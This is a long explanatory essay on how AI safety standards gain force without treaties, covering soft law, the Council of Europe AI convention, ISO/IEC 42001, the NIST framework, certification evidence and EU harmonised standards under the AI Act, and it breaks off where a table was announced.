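# How AI safety standards emerge without treaties: industry, standards bodies and informal diplomacy

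## What a standard is, and how a voluntary one can come to bind

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are written requirements and methods for judging whether an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, is safe enough. Some are technical documents on managing risk. Others are company policies describing the tests run on new models, or joint pledges signed by several companies or governments. Few binding international rules cover advanced AI, so most expectations of developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) come from these documents and from informal talks between governments. Their writers usually have no power to punish anyone for ignoring them. Some still gain force when a large customer, an insurer, a court or a legislature starts to rely on them, but others never do.

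Broadly, a standard is a documented requirement or method for repeated use, by which people can judge a product, process or organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it more narrowly in their Guide 2, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important interested party keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, even if agreement is not unanimous. A standards body is an organisation, such as ISO or IEC, with set procedures for reaching that kind of agreement.

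The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli define a standard more broadly than ISO/IEC, as any rule of quality or performance that an expert body lays down, whether it has official status or people simply follow it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, keep to the ISO/IEC definition because the broader one covers too many kinds of document to analyse at once. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would leave out most of what frontier developers follow. They note that industry consortia and government institutes now publish guidance and benchmarks that work much like formal standards, and that this overlap is one reason companies do not adopt the formal ones.

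A de facto standard is a specification that most of the market uses even though no standards body has formally adopted it. The PDF file format was one for years before ISO published it as a standard in 2008.

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Soft law consists of written commitments that set expectations but cannot be enforced in court as law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company or state that carries no legal duty of its own, although other bodies of law can attach consequences to it.

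### Obligation, precision and delegation

The line between hard and soft law is blurrier than the terms suggest. *The Concept of Legalization*, a 2000 article on international agreements by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, replaces it with three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the authority the parties give someone else to interpret and apply the rule. It is low for a consultative body in which members merely bargain, moderate for a body that gathers information and monitors conduct, and highest for a court or an agency with independent powers. As the article defines them, the scales vary independently, so an agreement can be binding but vague, or precise but optional.

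Two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, used the scales to explain why governments so often choose a weaker promise when a binding one is more credible. They argued that softer agreements are quicker to negotiate, restrict states less, and leave room to learn while the facts are uncertain. All of these reasons apply to AI.

The scales also work for documents that companies and standards bodies write. One example is the demand that a developer should test a model before release for dangerous cyber capability, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. That demand might take the following five forms.

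| Form | Hypothetical wording | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers should understand the cyber risks of a model before they release it. | Nobody in particular | Criticism |
| Company policy | We test each new frontier model for cyber capability. If it reaches our "high" level, we add safeguards before launch. | The company's own staff, sometimes with testers it invites | Embarrassment, possibly a deception case |
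| Technical standard | Run this set of intrusion tasks with these tools, ten attempts per task, safeguards off. Report the success rate and its margin of error. | A certifier, if the company hires one | No certificate |
| Code | Signatories run the test on every model above a set size and send the results to the code's secretariat before release. | The secretariat | A public finding, expulsion, or closer attention from a regulator |
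| Statute | No developer may release a covered model before it files its test results with the regulator. | The regulator and the courts | Fines, or an order to stop |

Instruments with more legal force are not necessarily more precise. The technical standard is the most exact of the five, but it binds nobody. It may also set no level at which release has to stop, because measuring cyber capability is different from deciding how much of it is too much. The company policy does set such a level, but the company chooses it, judges whether the model has reached it, and can rewrite the policy the week before launch. A code removes that last power, since one signatory cannot amend a shared text alone. The statute has the strongest penalty, but legislators rarely write test protocols, and a real statute might require only "appropriate" testing, which someone else then has to define.

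### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty already contains a version of the same demand. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 16 obliges each party to adopt measures that require, "where appropriate", testing of AI systems before first use and after significant modification. The article ranks high on obligation but low on precision, because it does not specify which systems need a test, what the test should measure or what result is acceptable. It would cover cyber capability only as a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

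Delegation is weak too, at least internationally. Each party must set up its own independent oversight mechanism and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can interpret the convention, make recommendations and help parties settle disputes amicably, but it is not a court and cannot impose fines.

Article 3 narrows the convention's scope considerably. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, each party declares whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. National defence is outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available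 for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That last exclusion is awkward for frontier models, because a model with strong cyber skills can do damage or be stolen before its developer releases it to anyone. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemptions, especially the one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect.

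The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. LexBlog explained at the time of signing that it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. China has not signed. On ratifying, the EU declared that it will carry out its duties towards private companies through its own AI Act, which suggests that ratification changed little for companies already under that law.

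Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) covers an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this "expressive hard law". Governments earn a reputation for backing binding rules while the mechanisms that would hold them to those rules remain inactive. Signing still has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio attributed the delay partly to slow domestic approval, which can involve parliaments and several ministries, and partly to caution about what the Conference of the Parties might come to expect.

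Few other international rules are both binding and specific to AI. The EU's AI Act binds companies, but it is the law of one bloc. A few digital trade agreements have articles on AI. In one of them, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, the parties promise only to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks. General treaties on human rights and trade also apply to AI.

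### How a voluntary standard gains force

Some standards need no enforcement. A railway that lays track to a different gauge cannot run its neighbour's trains, so it has good reason to conform. Roberts and Ziosi contrast these with standards that address harm to outsiders, which usually need a push from regulation, reputation or commerce. Cyber testing standards are of the second kind, because the developer pays for the test and any delay, while the benefit goes to a hospital or power company that an attacker would otherwise have hit. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported that take-up of international AI standards is generally low, though some, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, are beginning to find users. The push to adopt a standard can come in seven ways.

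The most direct way for a voluntary standard to become binding is through a buyer's contract. If a customer makes the standard a condition of purchase and the supplier fails to meet it, the customer can sue for breach of contract. In some industries, a few dominant retailers or manufacturers have changed the conduct of their whole supply chain this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single buyer has much influence. Governments may be the exception. Faveri and colleagues list procurement conditions among the ways a state can steer companies without a mandate. The cyber test poses a further difficulty, because a bank buying a model cares whether it leaks the bank's data but has less reason to care whether somebody else could use the same model to attack a third party.

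Certification is a written finding by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard, and accreditation is official recognition that the certifier is competent. A certificate is commercially useful because a company can show it to every customer instead of opening its files to each one. How much it proves depends on the standard behind it. A certifier working from a management standard might confirm that a developer has a procedure for cyber testing without looking at a model's test results. The company normally pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient.

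An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless the client meets a standard. For example, American fire insurers backed the testing organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because badly made electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. A cyber insurer could similarly ask an AI developer for its test results. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which are sparse for frontier models, and they can instead exclude the risk from the policy. Developers rich enough to bear their own losses may not need the cover.

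Courts can give a voluntary standard legal weight through negligence law, which makes people who fail to take reasonable care pay for the resulting harm. Judges treat industry practice and published standards as evidence of what reasonable care is. If most developers ran a cyber test and one did not, the victim of an attack that used that developer's model could cite the others' practice as evidence that it had not taken reasonable care. But the standard is not conclusive for either side. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. After a cyber attack, causation would probably be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, because the attacker chose to commit the crime and the developer would argue that another model would have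 served him as well. Legislatures can strengthen such claims by writing the duty of care into a statute. Colorado did so in 2024 for discrimination by AI systems, though a task force was already reworking the law by 2025, according to Faveri and colleagues.

Incorporation by reference, in which a law adopts an outside standard by naming it, is the most complete way to make a voluntary standard mandatory. Many American states and cities have made the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, part of their building law. A legislature could do the same with the cyber test, and the exact protocol in the third row of the table would then carry the penalties in the fifth row. A reference to a dated edition freezes the method, which is a serious problem in a field where a test can become too easy within a year. Referring to "the latest version" instead lets a private body change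 the law. The European standards for the AI Act will use a gentler version, in which a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law, but companies may show compliance in other ways.

Deception law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company publicly promises a cyber test and skips it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it for deceptive commercial practices, even if no American statute requires the test. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can lead to money penalties. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over misleading statements to users of the Safari browser that the FTC said violated an earlier order. EU consumer law has a similar rule for companies that break a code of conduct they claim to follow, but only if the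 commitment is firm and verifiable. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk for the company, which can avoid that risk by promising less or using words like "aim" and "where feasible".

Trade law can also push governments to follow voluntary standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Peru won a case against the European Communities under this article in 2002. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, while a voluntary international food standard allowed Peru's species to carry the name with a qualifier, and Europe had to change its rules. Roberts and Ziosi think the exceptions are broad enough that national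 rules diverge in practice. Governments could easily invoke them for a cyber test, because the agreement lists national security among the legitimate objectives. The article has no effect on a country that chooses not to regulate. It also covers only goods, and it is unsettled whether a model that customers reach over the internet is a good or a service. The narrow definition of a standard matters here, because a company's safety policy is not an international standard under the article, however many rivals copy it.

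### Judging a standard

A standard's practical weight depends on who wrote it, what it requires, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and whom it doesn't cover. Requirements, checking and the consequences of a breach correspond fairly closely to precision, delegation and obligation. Authorship matters because companies that write their own rule tend to know the subject best and also have the most to lose from a strict one. Coverage is easy to overlook, but even if ten careful developers all run the cyber test, people are still exposed to an eleventh who releases an equally capable model without it, and that developer may be in a country whose government took no part in the talks.

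An informal standard must meet a stricter test to replace a law. It must produce the same conduct as the law would, even when complying requires a sacrifice. Suppose a developer runs the cyber test a week before launch and finds that the model is over the threshold, just after a rival has released something comparable. If the developer holds the model back, the standard has had the effect of a law. If it launches and revises its policy afterwards, its earlier compliance showed only that testing required little sacrifice. The comparison should be with laws as enforced, since companies break binding rules too, and a fine that is small next to the revenue from a launch may not stop them. A long record of compliance is weak evidence if no developer ever had to give anything up. A single launch that a company delayed at real cost, or a threshold that it loosened just as a model was about to cross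 it, is better evidence of whether the standard can replace a law.

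## ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework: voluntary standards for managing AI risk

The two best-known voluntary documents on managing AI risk are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no regulatory power. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no official certificate for the NIST framework. Both explain how an organisation should identify risks, assign responsibility and keep records, but let it decide how much risk to accept.

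### How ISO/IEC 42001 came about

ISO and IEC handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, which set up an AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are countries, each represented by one national standards body. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observing members may read them and comment. The American body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and its *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited American specialists to join. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members, up from 22 and 14 in its early days, along with more than 800 experts, 40 published standards and 61 active projects.

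ISO/IEC 42001 took just over four years to develop. According to the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. A working group of experts then wrote the drafts. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub posted a last call for public comments, due in early January 2023, so the text was already well advanced when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December.

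Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for both organisations, a new project in a committee of this size needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them must promise to supply experts. A final draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Abstentions and objections without technical reasons do not count. If all 49 participating members voted and no observing member did, thirteen objections would stop a draft. A regional bloc could do that, though neither the United States nor China could alone. On the early membership list, 11 of the 22 participating members were EU countries.

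China has been a participating member from the start, and in November 2024 a Chinese delegate led the working group on computational methods. Developing countries made up more than a third of the membership in 2025 but hold few of the leading positions. China and South Africa were the only countries listed with officers in November 2024 that were not rich. Money probably explains much of this, because drafting takes years and ISO does not pay delegates for their time. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the same problem for small firms and civil-society groups, and reports that large technology companies have disproportionate influence over committee outcomes. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations in liaison with SC 42. These organisations can follow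 the work and comment on it but cannot vote.

### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines that an organisation maintains and keeps improving.

The developer from the previous section must decide whether a new model's cyber skills are too dangerous to release. If it follows ISO/IEC 42001, its leaders adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for it. Staff identify the risk that customers will use the model to break into computer systems, estimate how likely and how harmful that is, and compare the result with criteria the company wrote itself. They also assess the possible impact on people outside the company. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the company must justify any it leaves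 out. After release, it monitors the model, audits its own procedures and corrects failures. Another annex covers safety, security and robustness, according to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), but only as guidance on objectives the company might choose.

A developer could complete all these steps, set a lenient threshold for cyber capability and release the model. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes process standards, which prescribe procedures, from outcome standards, which set a level of performance that a system must reach. Auditors can check procedures fairly easily, but a company may follow them only to tick boxes. Outcome standards are harder to audit and easier to game. Schiff notes that even the ISO/IEC technical reports on bias and robustness often don't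 set numerical thresholds.

### Auditors, certifiers and accreditors

A company that wants a certificate hires a private certification body, since ISO does not carry out inspections itself. The auditors first review the company's documents and then check, through interviews and records, whether staff follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the auditors find a serious failure and the company does not correct it, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The company then loses a marketing asset and perhaps a contract, but it pays no fine and can keep selling its model.

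An accreditor, usually one national body per country, approves certifiers. Certifiers of every kind of management system follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The newer ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management, such as what their auditors must know about AI. SC 42 agreed to ballot that project at its meeting in October and November 2022, and ISO/IEC (2024) cleared the draft for its final stage in October 2024. The standard was published in 2025, well over a year after companies could first seek certification. Britain's national accreditor did not approve its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, until January 2026.

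Even a rigorous audit is narrow in scope. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA points out that a certificate confirms a company has a process for managing AI risk but does not guarantee that nobody can misuse its model. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly contrast AI governance with ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, which covers how a company manages security. AI governance also has to deal with what a model does, and a model can respond to new prompts in ways that nobody saw during the audit. A certificate may also cover only part of the business. Bologa notes that Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to learn whether it includes a given model.

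### Who holds the certificate, and who asks for it

Many private certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so any worldwide total depends on what they report, but the well-known holders are easier to identify. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

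Corporate customers are the main reason to get certified. The London video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave it a structure for managing AI risk, security and privacy while laws struggled to keep up. Microsoft accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence from suppliers of AI services. A large vendor can absorb the cost of auditors and consultants, but a small one may not be able to. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a proposal in April for a handbook to help small firms. Like the bank in the previous section, customers ask mostly about their own exposure rather than harm to third parties.

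Insurers have been slower to rely on ISO/IEC 42001. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that excludes these claims has no reason to ask how well a client manages the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, instead combines insurance with audits and its own standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). AIUC-1 calls for repeated technical tests of the agent itself, so it comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to judging a product. An insurer that pays for failures also has more reason to want a strict test than a certifier that collects a fee either way. But the insurance covers losses to a business and its customers from problems such as leaked data or wrong answers. Losses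 from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could exceed what any policy would pay.

### The NIST framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NIST to write a voluntary framework, which NIST released in January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it is free to read. It groups its advice under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability. *Map* covers what a system is for, who uses it and who it might harm. *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks found in mapping. *Manage* covers deciding what to do about those risks, including whether development or release should go ahead.

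In the cyber example, a developer using the framework would decide in advance who can stop a launch, describe the likely attackers and victims, run intrusion tests, and then record its decision and its reasons. NIST deliberately does not set a risk tolerance. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. The risks include confident false statements, help with chemical or biological weapons, and help with cyberattacks. The profile is much more specific than the original framework about which dangers to look for, but it still sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back. NIST also houses CAISI, a US centre that tests models directly, but the framework does not require developers to submit models to it.

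NIST can also revise the text when the government changes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity policies from the framework. An international standard is harder to redirect, because each government has only one vote.

Some American states have tried to give the framework legal value by offering a defence to companies that use it. Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, a company that found and fixed a violation of its duty of care could defend itself by showing that it followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026 to allow time for changes, and the defence would lose its value if those changes removed the duty.

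The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Few careful companies face much liability under it, so the defence gives them little extra reason to adopt the NIST framework.

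### The case for private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest argument for relying on standards such as these instead of detailed regulation. They do not claim that private standards are ideal but, following the economist Harold Demsetz, argue that they should be compared with regulation as it exists, which also suffers from delay, limited expertise and lobbying.

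The first is how rules get chosen. A regulator's mistaken specification binds everyone, whereas private standards compete and users can drop the bad ones. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. Mueller and Yoo concede that this works less well when a standard costs money and gives the adopter no immediate benefit, as with rules against algorithmic bias. Safety tests for frontier models have the same problem, because most customers would not notice a skipped cyber test the way they notice a weak Wi-Fi signal.

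Mueller and Yoo's remedy is the threat of regulation. Companies that expect the state to step in if voluntary efforts look inadequate will adopt stricter standards to avoid it. They cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), who found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members and regulation was therefore more likely. Negligence and deception law add some pressure too. But the threat has to be credible, and Mueller and Yoo recommend private standards partly because hostility to regulatory agencies has grown under the second Trump administration. That hostility also makes the state less likely to act.

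Engineers who build AI systems know more about their failures than officials do, and agencies struggle to match salaries that can reach $800,000 for a new PhD. But companies may write rules to suit themselves. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies lobby regulators too, and that chip makers, model developers and application builders often want different things. These differences may stop one company from dominating, but all the companies could still prefer a weak safety rule. Mueller and Yoo's proposal to require consensus within each group of stakeholders is a better safeguard, because the other groups could not outvote civil-society members who make up 15 per cent of a committee.

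On speed, they point out that ChatGPT forced European lawmakers to rework the AI Act during drafting, and that fixed thresholds for computing power can quickly become outdated. They also warn against standardising before engineers know what works. But a committee that needs broad agreement among dozens of countries is not obviously faster than a legislature. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from an approved project plan to publication, while the AI Act took about 39 from the European Commission's proposal to entry into force. The ITU gives 18 to 36 months as the usual range for formal standards. Companies could still use the ISO text sooner, because the act's main duties start later.

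The argument is strongest on geographical reach. A private standard can cross borders without a treaty, and a certificate means much the same in London as in San Francisco. Mueller and Yoo accept that geopolitical rivalry can distort the process. They cite a report that Chinese companies voting in a telecommunications standards election had to prove they had backed the Huawei candidate. A standard can also spread without gaining legal effect. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, published the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026, but the EU has commissioned separate standards for the AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 was not written around that law's duties to protect the public.

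Mueller and Yoo also criticize the existing institutions. Independent experts have to work through national bodies to take part in ISO/IEC, and the text of 42001 cost 199 Swiss francs in July 2025, although the standard is supposed to benefit the public. They consider NIST's framework only a first step, since it leaves out many technical questions. They therefore argue mostly for better standards bodies than the ones that wrote these two documents.

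### What happened with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

Two older management standards provide evidence of what certification tends to achieve. ISO 9001, for quality, was first published in 1987 as part of a family of standards, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, dates from 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both judge procedures, but researchers have had decades to compare certified firms with others. Well-run firms may be more likely to seek certification, in which case a simple comparison would credit the standard with strengths the firms already had.

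To estimate the effect of certification, studies of ISO 9001 usually match certified firms to similar uncertified ones. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) studied publicly traded American manufacturers and found that certified firms had significantly better financial performance three years later. Levine and Toffel (2010) matched nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that adopters were more likely to survive and had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Any gain in safety was small, since the total cost of workplace injuries did not fall. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences, such as a new manager who both sought the certificate and improved the business.

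Better results also do not prove that a firm changed how it works. Terlaak and King (2006) followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years and found that they grew faster after ISO 9000 certification, but operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers, so the certificate apparently helped firms win customers who could not easily inspect their work. A company buying access to a frontier model is in a similar position.

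ISO 14001 is a more useful precedent for AI safety, because pollution, like a cyberattack, harms people who never bought the product. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after the analysis controlled for past emissions, past compliance and the choice to join. This is evidence that a voluntary standard with weak penalties can reduce harm to outsiders. But these facilities were already subject to the Clean Air Act, and regulators had data on their emissions. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that results also depended on how thoroughly certified facilities implemented the standard, which a buyer cannot tell from the certificate. Researchers cannot yet repeat this work for ISO/IEC 42001, because there is no public record of harm from AI models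 comparable to an emissions inventory.

The way auditors are paid may matter as much as the text of the standard. Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their own certifier. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied a similar arrangement in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

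## European standards written to carry out the AI Act

The European Union gives some voluntary standards much more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42001 has. Its AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Regulators presume that a company following the relevant standard meets the requirements it covers. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models have separate rules, so these standards do not cover testing a frontier model for dangerous cyber skills, but they do apply to a hiring tool built on such a model.

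Since 1985, EU legislation for goods such as toys has stated the essential requirements, and standards have supplied the methods for meeting them. For AI, the standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act.

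### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, which they may decline. It sent one for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The Commission described the later steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups. Seven Commission officials observe the work, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write or vote on the text.

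When a draft is ready, the national members put it out for public enquiry, and anyone may comment. JTC 21 revises the text and the members hold a formal vote. The members come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. If the standard passes, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

At that point a company still gains nothing under the AI Act by following the standard. The Commission first has to assess whether the standard does what the Act requires. It can hire consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its AI Office and in-house scientific service. The assessors use a checklist to judge whether a standard is consistent with the Act, avoids interpreting the Act's legal requirements, is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and has reproducible tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference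 to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

That citation creates the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, which the European Commission restated in its 2025 request, regulators must presume that a high-risk system following a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still show that the system falls short, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does not have to prove compliance from scratch. A provider may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, at its own expense and risk. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

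Following a standard can also spare a company an outside inspection. Providers of hiring tools and most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance, though national authorities may check them later. The provider of a biometric identification system may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, a certifier that a government has approved, to assess the system. A large provider that fails to meet its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

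By the start of December 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had been adopted and given legal effect. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning a provider's written procedures for matters such as design, testing and incident reports. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to every sector and forming part of a larger suite of standards. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), described the benefit of following the standard as a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption therefore does not cover the AI system itself, and a provider could follow EN 18286 and still sell a hiring tool that violates the Act's rules on data or accuracy.

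Under Article 41, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard is cited or likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Following common specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A company that uses another solution must justify it as at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to ignore than a standard.

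The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, although the standards were already late. It preferred a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

### Risk management in the Act and in the draft standard

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to manage risk throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

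CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, expands this into about 30 pages of requirements. Top management has to adopt a policy on how the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Staff write a plan, trace each risk from its source to the harm it could cause, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. They then apply controls in a prescribed order of preference, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep collecting information after the sale. The draft also adds a note to the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse that misuse can be intentional, so a provider following the draft would have to plan for deliberate misuse as well as honest mistakes.

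The draft goes little further than the Act on how much risk is acceptable. It requires each provider to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If a hiring tool ranks applicants over 55 below younger people with the same record, the provider has to document the problem, estimate how many applicants it affects, try to remove the bias, and compare the remaining gap with its criteria. The provider still decides whether a gap of 2 per cent or 10 per cent is too large. A regulator who disagreed would have to show that the criteria were not objective, or that the provider could feasibly have reduced the gap further.

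Letting providers write their own criteria is reasonable in one respect, because the same document has to serve credit scoring, exam marking and medical imaging, and no single level would suit them all. Other JTC 21 standards may also give more specific methods for measuring bias or accuracy. But the clause fits poorly with the Commission's checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product rather than the provider's competence, yet the draft has a clause on staff competence. The Commission may well ask for changes before it cites the text.

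The draft deals with harm to people and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting Article 17 partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

### How late standards delayed the law

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, a very optimistic deadline of less than two years. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, a European standard takes six years on average. JTC 21 also had to start from a bill that Parliament and the member states were still rewriting, and the final text was not finished until June 2024. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

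By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had decided to let a draft skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 would then address any comments in the next version, after publication. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. It saves time by publishing texts with known faults, and it removes the last point at which national members can reject a draft. EN 18286 apparently still went to a formal vote, which iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*, lists as having closed on 11 June 2026.

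The other main standards were much further behind. The table draws on the drafts and on iTeh's entries for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

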